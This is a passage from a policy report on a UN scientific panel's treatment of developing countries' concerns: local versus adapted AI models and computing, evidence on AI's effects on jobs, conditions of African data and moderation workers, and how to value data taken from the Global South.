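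Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a panel member who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, argues that African countries should identify their most important problems before they choose technology, infrastructure or data (allAfrica, *Africa Needs Its Own AI Solutions, Not Borrowed Ones, Says Expert*, 2026).

#### Adapting existing models

The main advantage of adaptation is that it is cheap. A team can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, rent chips for a short time and train the model further on local data. The panel noted that sensitive records can then stay in the country and that the developer cannot withdraw the model. A system for one well-defined task is also easier to regulate. Software that diagnoses a single disease, for example, fits within existing rules for medical products.

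In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's approach would reinforce the concentration that the panel described. If countries focus on adopting AI, they may become even more dependent on American and Chinese infrastructure. The panel's own ratings give this argument some support. It judged that outsiders have no control over a proprietary model and medium control over an open-weight one. Outsiders can adapt an open-weight model but not reproduce it, and its developer may decide not to publish the next version.

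Adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, so a country that adapts one also needs people who can test the adapted model, which adds to the cost.

#### Building computing power at home

The panel reported that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for autonomy, bargaining power and national security. A foreign supplier that can cut off the computing that a country's hospitals or tax system depend on can demand large concessions. Morocco made a similar case at a UN meeting on open-source AI. It said it wants to produce AI suited to its own languages and culture, which requires cloud capacity, computing power, cybersecurity and resilient hosting (United Nations, *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models*, 2026, automatic transcript).

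There is a little evidence that locally built systems can work better than foreign ones. The panel cited an AI assistant in a national health application that was 93% accurate in deciding what care patients needed first, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. The assistant is Russian and the panel's source was a trade magazine, so this is weak evidence for making a large investment elsewhere.

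The strongest objection is that a national data centre removes only part of the dependence. Its owner still has to buy chips, and the panel found that at several steps in making them, a single company controls at least 80% of the world market. The centre also needs reliable electricity, which many poor countries cannot yet provide to homes and clinics. T20 South Africa warns that AI requires billions in investment while the "goalposts" keep moving, so a government could spend years paying for machines that are already out of date.

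Morocco has used a foreign partner as well as its own infrastructure. In September 2026, according to Boechat, its digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija.

#### Sharing regional facilities

Sharing computing clusters would spread the cost. Malawi's weather service might need a large cluster for only a few weeks a year, and neighbouring countries could use it the rest of the time. The panel thought AI had become so expensive to develop that coalitions might have to pool their data, money, computing power, energy and talent.

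According to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*, the UN's advisory body had proposed something similar on a global scale: a network to give researchers computing resources and datasets, and a fund to invest in computing power and models. The Secretary-General later reported to the General Assembly on how much financing countries needed, how much was available and what options they had, according to the United Nations document. In July 2026, the panel still described the fund as a proposal.

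The network has made more progress. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions to join it, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. But nominating an institution requires very little of a government and does not by itself give a researcher in Dakar time on a computer in Bengaluru.

Shared facilities also need rules that a national one doesn't. The members have to agree on who pays, who hosts the machines, and whose work comes first when a flood and an epidemic strike at the same time. Laws on medical records may stop a hospital from sending its data across a border. The host country could also cut off its neighbours in a dispute, leaving them as vulnerable as they were when they relied on a foreign cloud company.

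## What do these governments want to know about work?

Developing countries have raised two concerns about work. Many of their governments fear that AI will take existing jobs or stop new ones from appearing. The African Union called for research on the labour market in 2024, and in 2026 Kenya raised job losses with the panel and the G77 raised unemployment in talks on the Global Dialogue. Unions and researchers also worry about how contractors treat the people who label data and moderate content for technology companies. Danish, writing for the South Centre, touched on both, pointing out that developing countries supply the AI economy with labour but capture little of the value.

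Job losses from AI and the effects of content moderation on workers need different evidence. Payroll records could show that AI is replacing bank clerks in Nairobi, but not how a moderator in the same city copes with watching violent videos all day.

### What exposure measures

Economists usually start with exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), uses an index that covers nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. The index combines a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modelling. It gives each occupation an average score and a measure of how much its tasks differ.

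The second number helps separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might improve. If AI could do nearly everything a data-entry clerk does, the clerk's job has a high average and little variation, which suggests a risk of automation. A clinic manager might hand the monthly report to AI but still have to calm an angry patient, so AI is more likely to assist the manager than to replace them.

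Gmyrek and colleagues found that about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from jobs at risk of automation. These make up 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026) reports that AI could complement a further 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries.

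None of these percentages is a forecast of job losses. An employer may have no reason to automate a task if people do it more cheaply. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, more than many offshore human agents cost. Other forecasters may expect AI prices to keep falling, but the comparison with local wages would still matter.

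Demand can also grow. If AI halves the cost of preparing a tax return, small shops that couldn't afford an accountant before may hire one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that employment in developing countries has increased in the sectors most exposed to AI. Those sectors may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, but anyone who treated exposure as a forecast of job losses would have expected employment there to fall.

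### Why exposure misleads in poorer countries

People with the same job title do different work in different countries, and most indices of AI exposure don't account for this. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries did substantially less non-routine analysis, the kind of task generative AI is best at, even within highly exposed occupations. For example, an accounts officer in Malawi may file paper receipts while one in Warsaw builds a spreadsheet model. Standard measures therefore overstate AI's likely benefits and harms in poorer countries.

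Internet access complicates this further. ILO and World Bank researchers found that in Latin America and the Caribbean, people without basic digital technology at work held nearly half of the jobs AI could improve. Gmyrek and colleagues later found a similar pattern worldwide. People whose jobs AI could automate usually have an adequate connection, even in low-income countries, while many of those it could help do not. A bank clerk in the capital could lose her job to AI before a rural teacher can use it to prepare a lesson. Developing countries may therefore see the disruption sooner than the benefits.

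Few jobs are at risk, but they are unusually good ones. Office work makes up a disproportionate share of skilled employment in poorer countries, and clerical jobs helped bring women into paid work in countries that are now rich. Drawing on the Latin American research, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that exposure there falls mainly on urban, educated workers in formal jobs. A low national average can hide a serious threat to this group.

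The gains have also gone to few people so far. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, values the time people save with AI at $2.7 trillion a year worldwide. In developing economies, nearly all of the value comes from a small group of professionals.

### Evidence from the United States and Denmark

To learn whether AI has already put people out of work, economists have to look at employment itself. The UN panel set two studies side by side. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow young workers in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in Denmark who use AI chatbots with similar people who don't. Both teams have published newer versions: *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar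 and Chen, 2026) and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026).

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ADP payroll records | Survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked to official monthly records |
| Comparison | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Chatbot users and comparable non-users in the same occupation |
| Latest records | June 2026 | December 2024 |
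| Result | Relative employment 15% lower by July 2025 and 19% lower by June 2026 | No effect on earnings or hours; the data rule out average earnings effects above 2% |
| Source | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |

The 19% relative decline compares two groups of occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 jobs at the start, that leaves 89 in the first group and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, and employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job displacement across the economy.

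They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

In Denmark, AI changed people's work more than their pay. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job, and 98% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found no effect for early-career jobs or the heaviest users. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that early-career employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but found that the firms adopting AI were not driving the fall.

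The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the two teams also measured different things. If shops started writing their own advertisements with a chatbot, every marketing agency in Copenhagen might hire fewer graduates, whether or not it used AI itself. Comparing agencies that use AI with agencies that do not would then show no effect, while comparing marketing with nursing would show a decline in marketing. The Danish records also end before AI agents could do long office tasks with little supervision, while the American gap was still growing in 2026.

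### The problem of informal work

Both studies depend on records that leave out many workers in developing countries. Informal workers have no registered employer, and often no contract or social insurance. A woman who types letters and fills in forms for cash outside a government office in Kampala appears in no payroll database. If her customers start using a chatbot to write their letters, her income may halve without any official body noticing.

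Even an accurate count of jobs could miss harm to workers. Few people in poor countries can afford to be unemployed, so someone who loses an office job may be selling vegetables the next week and still count as employed. Researchers would have to measure earnings and hours to detect the harm. Losing the same share of income may also hurt this worker more than a Danish one, because few people in developing countries have social insurance.

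The UN panel warned that policy based on existing evidence may not fit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The World Bank found that job displacement after ChatGPT's release was much stronger in high-income countries than elsewhere. This is consistent with their higher exposure, but the Ugandan government cannot learn from it what has happened to people like the letter writer.

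### Outsourcing in South Asia

In developing countries, the workers in business process outsourcing (BPO) most resemble the young Americans. A company in London or New York pays a BPO firm abroad to answer its customers' calls, keep its accounts or process its claims. These jobs are mostly formal, are done on computers, and are common first jobs for graduates.

World Bank economists have studied AI's effects on jobs using a database of 28 million online job advertisements from 2020 to 2025, according to the Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* The World Bank (2025) reported that after ChatGPT's release, South Asian listings for the jobs AI could most easily replace fell by around 20% relative to other occupations. Moderately educated young people were the most vulnerable.

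*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) showed that hiring in business process outsourcing slowed while exports surged. This bears on whether companies gain by replacing workers or by making them more productive. Outsourcing firms may be doing both, selling more services with fewer new recruits. But exports could have risen for other reasons, and job advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment, since a firm that stops advertising may still keep all its current staff.

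The evidence on software is less clear. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) covers 4,509 firms that had staff in India before AI coding assistants arrived. It estimates that technical hiring in India fell by about 6% after a year, twice the fall in the firms' home countries. However, the margin of error runs from a fall of a third to a rise of a third.

Freelancers have less protection than employees because clients can stop posting work. Posts for writing and coding jobs on one large platform fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

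The same paper cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents 15% more productive, with the largest gains among the least experienced. A call centre could use such an assistant to train recruits faster and win new clients. If it won no new clients, it could handle the same calls with about 13% fewer people.

AI is also creating jobs in the region. The share of South Asian job listings related to AI rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025. But a call-centre agent may not have the skills for these jobs, and most AI jobs are outside the region. Business Today reports that job listings in high-income countries were more than five times as likely to mention AI skills as those in middle-income countries.

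### How the data-work chain operates

AI developers and social media companies need people to label images, rate a model's answers and remove violent or abusive posts. They often pay an outsourcing firm, which hires and supervises the workers and returns the labelled data. Some workers have contracts as "customer service representatives", which hides what they do. Other developers use online platforms that assign tasks to people at home.

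With this arrangement, a worker who has nightmares after months of watching violent videos may not know who is responsible. The platform company can say that the contractor is the employer, and the contractor can say that its client set the targets. Moderators have sued Meta over conditions at its contractors, including Sama, a San Francisco company with operations in Kenya.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identified 17 data-work companies, ten of which together operate in 43 African countries. Most of the clients were in North America and Europe. Six of the 17 companies had their headquarters in Africa.

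### Pay and psychological harm

The same team surveyed 81 workers about their conditions. All questions were optional, so the number of answers varies.

- **Pay:** 47 of 58 respondents earned $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings of $590 in Kenya. (Pidoux and colleagues put this at 42, which leaves out the five who earned under $100.)
- **Contracts:** 15 of 63 had contracts of less than three months, and seven had none. All but one of the 15 had worked for Sama.
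- **Hours:** 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours a day, the legal standard in the countries surveyed.
- **Stress:** 54 of 63 reported high emotional stress, and 47 a lack of psychological support.
- **Silence:** 52 of 63 feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements.

These answers are good evidence that serious problems exist, but they can't show how common the problems are. The African Content Moderators Union distributed the survey through its own network. Five of the paper's authors are union members who used to work for Sama or another contractor, Majorel, and believe they lost their jobs because of their activism. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were unemployed, and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. Pidoux and colleagues do not claim the sample is representative.

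The survey also covers moderation much better than the rest of data work, since only three people worked purely as data labellers. Someone who draws boxes around cars in street photographs may be badly paid but does not watch killings, so the stress figures may not apply to them. The survey also did not include clinical diagnoses. To measure lasting harm, researchers would need clinical questionnaires, ideally including some completed before people started the job, and a comparison with call-centre staff who see no violent material.

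Whether $400 a month is low pay depends on the worker's alternatives. Someone who would otherwise sell phone credit on the street may be better off as a moderator, while a graduate who could have found an office job may be worse off. All five union authors have degrees. Economists would compare data workers with people of the same age and education in the same city. Pidoux and colleagues had no such comparison group and gave the Kenyan average only as context. A favourable comparison would not excuse a contractor for offering no counselling.

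Sama describes itself as an "ethical AI company". Fairwork, a project that assesses working conditions, documented a culture of fear there, but acknowledged that managers had engaged with its findings and committed to improvements. Pidoux and colleagues argue that continuing legal cases and protests show that the problems persist. But the dispute is unresolved, and a court may still side with the companies.

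The workers in the union want better conditions and recognition as skilled workers, but they do not object to the work itself. Kenya's government wants more of these jobs because it sees outsourcing as a way to reduce youth unemployment. These aims can conflict, since clients choose locations partly for their low labour costs and could move if one country alone raised its standards. An international assessment could help by comparing conditions across countries.

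Data workers may also lose their jobs to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that high-quality human labels have become a bottleneck, and that developers are turning to synthetic data and automated feedback. If a government built its employment plans around labelling, demand could shrink before it had trained enough people.

### The data that researchers lack

The panel wrote much more about jobs than about data work. It argued that researchers should study tasks, new kinds of work and job quality, not only count the jobs AI displaces. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the panel cautioned that new jobs do not appear automatically and may not be good ones. It also warned against simply believing companies that attribute layoffs to AI, because some exaggerate what their AI can do.

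The panel said current research does not allow a clear conclusion about AI's overall effect on work. It cited one scenario in which wages fall sharply once AI can do more than about 80% of tasks, even as output rises roughly tenfold. Small effects in Denmark in 2024 are weak evidence against that scenario, because AI could do far less than 80% of tasks at the time.

The panel's July report mentions data work only as "data collection and annotation", one link in an AI supply chain whose effects need further investigation. It gives no figures for pay, injuries or the number of workers. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa, so the panel had little to review.

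Household surveys would help most with measuring informal work, because interviewers visit homes instead of asking employers. Gmyrek and colleagues have already used standardised household surveys from nine West African countries to estimate exposure to AI. Statistical offices could add a few questions about what people do at work, what they earned last month, and whether they or their customers have started using AI. Interviewers would have to return to the same people, because one visit would not be enough to distinguish the effect of a chatbot from that of a bad harvest.

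AI developers also hold some of the evidence. Some of them promised data at the New Delhi summit, and if they break it down by occupation and country, it might show whether Indian call centres use AI to suggest replies to human agents or to answer customers without them.

Data-work contractors would have to disclose how many people they employ, on what contracts and pay, and for which clients. Pidoux and colleagues could find workforce figures for only ten of the 17 companies. Contractors could also let independent researchers randomly sample current and former workers from their payrolls, and waive those workers' confidentiality agreements for the research. Contractors have little reason to do this voluntarily, but clients could require it in their contracts.

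The UN panel cannot commission any of this, but the ILO, a UN agency that already publishes on jobs' exposure to AI, could run the surveys if governments paid for them.

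## What is data extraction, and can its value be measured?

Unlike data workers, who get at least a little pay, most people whose messages, recordings and medical scans help to train AI are paid nothing, and many do not know that they contributed. Critics call this data extraction. They argue that companies collect data from people in developing countries, process it abroad, build it into products and return little of the value.

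### The case against the companies

Suppose a company runs a free messaging app that is popular in Kampala. It stores users' messages and voice recordings on servers abroad, where its engineers use them to train a voice assistant. The company then sells the assistant to a Ugandan bank, but pays most of its salaries and taxes in other countries. The bank now depends on the company for a product trained on the Luganda of the bank's own customers.

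The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues in general terms that raw data routinely leaves developing countries without compensation or the informed consent of the people who generated it. It blames this partly on gaps in those countries' own data laws and enforcement, and warns that the countries could stay locked into supplying data.

The South Centre's later *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026), written for the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, argues that the providers of data bear the costs of collecting, labelling and hosting it, while large multinationals capture most of the value. The development magazine Third World Resurgence had made the case more strongly in 2024, describing companies as plundering data for almost nothing and selling expensive services back to the same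 countries. It credited the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, with the phrase "unequal exchange 2.0". Neither South Centre document estimates how much value the companies take.

### Four kinds of data

The argument covers very different things, and a search history does not raise the same problems as a folk remedy or a brain scan.

Platforms collect personal data such as searches, locations and purchases. In return, users usually get a free service, and any one person's record is worth little. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the phrase "data extraction through intimacy" to describe how AI companions gather sensitive details about their users. The panel raised this as a threat to privacy. That threat would remain even if companies paid for the data.

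Text and speech are plentiful online in English but scarce in most other languages. One radio station's archive might contain much of the recorded Luganda a developer could find. The station may own the copyright in its broadcasts, but nobody owns the language, so it is unclear whom else the developer should pay.

The public often pays to produce health and genetic data, because state hospitals buy the scanners and employ the staff. African populations are the most genetically diverse in the world, and drug companies can learn things from their genomes that they could not learn from European ones. But a leak of this data can harm patients, and a genome contains information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

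Traditional knowledge, such as the healing practices the African Union is concerned about, usually has no single author and is too old for copyright. A community may also want to keep some of it secret, in which case no price would be fair because the community does not want to sell.

### From "data colonialism" to government policy

The argument's best-known academic version comes from two media scholars, Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*. In a later summary, Couldry and Mejias (2022) object to the continuous extraction of economic value from human life through data, a concern they share with other critics of the technology industry, including Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote about "surveillance capitalism". Couldry and Mejias also place this extraction within the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism. On this view, companies treat people's lives as free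 raw material, much as colonial powers treated land.

Their thesis applies to people in rich and poor countries alike, but governments have turned it into a claim about countries. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, President Lula said that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating data from Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies "without equivalent return in value generation and income in our territories", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*. Brazil did not repeat the complaint when it addressed the UN panel in June, but Uganda made a similar one. The South Centre refers to developing countries' "sovereign rights over their data".

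Shifting the claim over data from people to countries affects who would receive any payment. If Brazil charged AI companies for Brazilian data, the money might go to the treasury and never reach the people who wrote the messages. Governments that claim rights over their citizens' data could also use those rights to monitor them. The sovereignty argument is therefore strongest for data the state itself produced, such as public hospital records, and weaker for private conversations.

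### The request to the UN panel

In April 2026, Danish asked the panel to determine the economic value that AI companies extract from the Global South, and how to keep "the greater share" of it in the countries of origin. The panel could try to estimate that value and report which policies have kept more of it in those countries. But whether the greater share should stay there is a political question, and answering it would come close to prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue is a better place for that decision because governments take part, and the South Centre itself asked the Dialogue to discuss how to share the benefits of data.

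The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not yet put a value on the data. Its July report listed the global AI supply chain among the subjects it could not yet draw confident conclusions about. The panel traced this chain from mining raw materials, through chip manufacturing, data collection and annotation, to disposing of old hardware.

The September brief was about AI agents. The accounts of the November brief published by Xinhua, Boechat and the UN Innovation Network include no estimate of what companies have taken. The panel can only review existing research, so somebody else would have to produce the estimates.

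### Valuing 10,000 hours of speech

Economists could value a dataset by what it cost to collect, by what buyers would pay for it, or by what it adds to a product. To see how much these values differ, suppose a Ugandan university records and transcribes 10,000 hours of Luganda. Every figure in this example is invented.

**Cost of collection.** Speakers receive $6 for each recorded hour. Transcribing that hour takes six hours of work at $4 an hour, or $24, and checking, equipment and storage add $10. The total is $40 per recorded hour, or $400,000 for the dataset. An accountant could verify this from receipts. But the method ties the value of data to local wages. If the university paid its transcribers twice as much, the value would rise to $640,000, although the recordings would be the same. Data from poor countries will tend to look cheap by this method because wages there are low.

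**Market price.** A commercial supplier charges $100 an hour for similar recordings in a widely spoken language. If the university sold copies to three companies at that price, it would earn $3 million. But there may be no such market for Luganda. A single interested company that knows the university is short of money might offer $15 an hour, or $150,000. An assessor who accepted this figure would be measuring the university's weak bargaining position, which is part of what critics of data extraction object to.

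One way to value voice recordings is to measure their contribution to the product. Engineers train one speech-recognition model with the recordings and one without them, and count the errors each makes. Economists then estimate how much profit the improvement brings. Suppose a company makes a profit of $800,000 a year for five years from a Luganda voice assistant that it could not have built without the recordings. Their contribution is then as much as $4 million, ignoring that money earned later is worth less. If the company could have made 80% of that profit with free radio recordings, the contribution falls to $800,000 over the five years.

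Suppose instead that a developer uses the university's recordings to help train a single model for hundreds of languages. The model is trained on 10 million hours of speech and earns a profit of $500 million a year, a tenth of which the developer credits to data. The university supplied 0.1% of the hours, so its share would be $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over five years.

| Method | Assumption | Value |
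|---|---|---|
| Cost of collection | $40 an hour | $400,000 |
| Cost of collection | Transcribers earn twice as much | $640,000 |
| Market price | One buyer at $15 an hour | $150,000 |
| Market price | Three buyers at $100 an hour | $3 million |
| Contribution | No product without the recordings | $4 million |
| Contribution | Free recordings nearly as good | $800,000 |
| Contribution | Share of the hours in a large model | $250,000 |

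The highest value is about 27 times the lowest. Whether anyone took anything can even depend on the method used. If a company had paid the university $300,000, it would have underpaid by $3.7 million according to the highest estimate and overpaid by $50,000 according to the estimate based on hours.

Contribution best fits Danish's question, which is about the value companies capture, but it also has the most serious problems. The assistant could not exist without chips and engineers either, so chip suppliers and engineers could each claim the same $4 million, and economists have no agreed way to divide it. Only the company has the models and accounts needed for the calculation. Cost is a better guide to the more modest question of whether the university could afford to do the work again.

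#### From one dataset to the Global South

Valuing a whole region's data would be much harder, since most of it has no record of sale or origin. A Swahili sentence on a website could have been written by someone in Kenya, Tanzania or Toronto. Researchers would also have to decide whether "value extracted" means everything companies earn from the data or only what remains after subtracting the value of what people receive, such as free email and translation.

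The total would probably be of little use for understanding the poorest countries. The South Centre cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries and 16% in the rural areas of those countries. People who are offline produce hardly any platform data, so companies presumably take far more from India and Brazil than from Malawi. For a farmer in Malawi, the problem may instead be that nobody has collected the data a crop-advice system would need to work on her land.

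Court cases sometimes put a price on data. In July 2026 an American judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused the company of violating their copyright to train its AI. The South Centre presents this as a visible case of companies profiting from others' data, and notes that rights holders in developing countries cannot easily get similar remedies. That is a fair complaint about access to justice, but the settlement is less useful as a measure of what the data is worth. The court had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and the remaining claim concerned pirated copies, so the sum mostly reflects what Anthropic risked losing at trial.

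### Is "extraction" the right word?

The comparison with mining is misleading in one respect because, unlike exported copper, copied data remains with its original owner. The university still has its recordings after a company copies them, and a start-up in Kampala can use them too. But critics are mainly concerned with who profits, and copying can still harm the original owner. If a large company releases a free Luganda assistant, the start-up may find no customers. If a community's secret remedy appears in a chatbot's answers, the community permanently loses the secret.

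A stronger objection is that one country's data adds very little to a large model. A developer that removed every English-language post by a Ugandan might notice no difference, and could replace them with posts from elsewhere. But measuring value by removing one contributor's data at a time can make everyone's data look worthless. Suppose two universities have similar Luganda recordings, and a company needs only one set to earn $4 million. Removing either set alone changes nothing, so each seems to be worth zero, yet removing both would cost the company the full $4 million.

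Economists can avoid this result with the Shapley value, which averages what each set adds over every order in which the company could have acquired the sets. Whichever set comes first adds $4 million and the other adds nothing. Each university comes first half the time, so each set is worth $2 million. This supports the idea that suppliers should bargain together. The method helps Ugandans who post in English less, because they share the credit with hundreds of millions of other people.

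A shortage of data could improve the suppliers' bargaining position. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that shortages of high-quality data and energy are holding back steady progress in AI. A developer that has already used most of the good English text may pay more for material it hasn't used, if it improves the model.

#### The cost of keeping data at home

The South Centre defends data localisation rules, which keep data within a country's borders. It says they can protect privacy and national security, prevent foreign companies from taking data for commercial use, and support local businesses. It also suggests "mandatory beneficiation", a term from mining, where some governments require companies to refine ore before exporting it. A similar rule for data might require companies to clean and label recordings locally.

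These rules could create jobs in a country that already has data centres and skilled engineers. Elsewhere, a hospital might have to pay more for local storage or do without a foreign diagnostic service. A small country also has little leverage, since a company may find it easier to leave than to build a data centre for a few thousand customers.

The South Centre's research page *Data Governance* also includes a different view, in the abstract of a paper that favours wider access to collected data and challenges protectionist measures. UNCTAD (2025) similarly argues that open data and open-source software can spread knowledge and resources and make AI more inclusive. Large foreign companies would also benefit from that openness.

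#### Communities that want to be included

For many speakers of smaller languages, being ignored by AI developers is worse than having their data extracted. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of them. More than 1,000 of the neglected languages already have the social and digital foundations for meaningful inclusion. The panel also cited recent studies which found that the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing.

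A community that asks too much for its recordings may therefore get nothing. If the company in the example expects a profit of $800,000, it will not pay $3 million, and Luganda speakers will have to use a worse assistant. Speakers who want their language in the model can still negotiate the terms. They could ask for free use of the finished system in public clinics, or for a copy of the cleaned and labelled recordings. Either might be worth more to them than a small payment, and would cost the company little.

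### Licences, trusts and national rules

A licence is the simplest way to set such terms. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African datasets. It lets people in developing countries use the data much as they would under an ordinary open licence, but requires users in rich countries to share benefits with the community that supplied it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected speech recordings from its own community and licenses them on the principle that it is their guardian and that projects using them should benefit Māori. A licence works only if the licensor can detect a breach and afford to go to court, and it is hard to prove that a particular recording was used to train a model.

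Data trusts go further by putting people's data in the hands of trustees, who have a duty to use it for those people's benefit. The South Centre favours this approach. Trustees could bargain on behalf of thousands of farmers who could not each negotiate with a company. GODAN, a network now based at the University of Nairobi, is one of the Centre's examples, but it fits the idea poorly because it promotes open data on farming and nutrition, which anyone can use without negotiating with trustees.

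Two larger systems give governments more control over data. India's AgriStack links registries of farmers, village maps and sown crops, and shares farmers' data with their consent. More than 75 developing countries use DHIS2, an open-source platform for health data. Governments own their DHIS2 systems and data, so a supplier cannot lock them in. The South Centre reports no figures on whether AgriStack has raised farmers' incomes or whether any health ministry has earned money from its data. Ghana has proposed a National Data Fund, which could pool money from government, donors and business to pay for data production.

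National laws are spreading faster than the means to enforce them. The South Centre cites the Global Data Barometer, an international survey, which found that data protection in Africa had momentum but faced substantial obstacles in funding, infrastructure and institutional capacity. A regulator without staff who can inspect a company's systems may have to rely on what the company tells it. The African Union's development agency has run workshops to help countries apply the Union's data policy framework and strengthen their regulators.

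*The new era of data colonialism*, an article in the Botswana newspaper Mmegi, proposes following the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic resources. Under the protocol, a company that wants to study a plant generally needs the source country's consent and must agree on how to share the benefits. A similar rule for AI would compensate a country when others used its datasets to train commercial systems. This approach suits the university's recordings better than text from the web, because the recordings have a clear origin.

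Governments have already faced the problem of origin with genetic data. Researchers can download a gene sequence from a public database without handling the plant, and a product may draw on sequences from dozens of countries. In 2024 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed on a fund to which larger companies that benefit from such data should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. These flat rates avoid the need to work out what each sequence was worth. On the same terms, the developer in the example would pay $5 million a year on its $500 million profit, whatever share of its data came from Uganda. However, contributions to the fund are voluntary, and the United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, is not a party to the convention.

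## Has attention moved away from catastrophic risk?

The UN panel gave little space to work and data in its July 2026 report, so developing countries' concerns did not dominate it. Those concerns could still have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk, and whether they did depends on what one counts. Only four of the 22 headings in the report's main lists concern the most capable AI systems. But the panel warned of catastrophic outcomes in the executive summary and devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control.

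### Counting the headings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organised its report around eight cross-cutting findings, seven subject areas and seven gaps in the evidence. It also listed possible subjects for future briefs.

The table below places each heading in one column, based on the main subject of its title. "Frontier AI" covers what the most capable systems can do and the dangers they pose. "Distribution and development" covers who has AI, who gains from it and what countries need in order to use it. Headings that fit both or neither are under "Other".

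| Part of the report | Frontier AI | Distribution and development | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight findings | Measurement of capabilities; AI agents | Concentration among a few developers; uneven inputs and outcomes; the AI divide; enabling conditions | Shared reality; human rights |
| Seven subject areas | AI science and its likely course | Uses in science, health, education and farming; the economy | Security, systems and environment; rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; governance and reliability |
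| Seven evidence gaps | Chemical and biological misuse | Productivity; jobs; the AI supply chain | Environment; governance instruments; effects on individuals and society |
| Briefs planned in July | None | None | Environment; child safety; governance instruments; possibly space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets |

In the first three rows, distribution headings outnumber frontier headings by nine to four. Sorting the headings differently would change the result slightly. The panel's finding "Only a handful of actors have trained frontier artificial intelligence models" is in the distribution column because it is about who builds the models, but someone could reasonably move it to the frontier column, which would leave the findings tied at three each. The subject area on security is also hard to place, because the panel put cyberattacks and loss of control in the same chapter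 as AI's energy and water use.

The panel's list of seven gaps does not include loss of control. The panel presented the seven as examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, so the omission does not mean its members thought the problem was solved. They wrote elsewhere in the report that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. When Indonesia asked on 19 June what the most important unanswered questions were, Bengio said one was how to make AI follow instructions, according to UN Transcripts.

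The list of planned briefs is poor evidence that development issues displaced catastrophic risk, because it has no brief on loss of control and none on jobs, data or the AI divide. The panel also said it might choose other subjects.

### What the panel wrote under the headings

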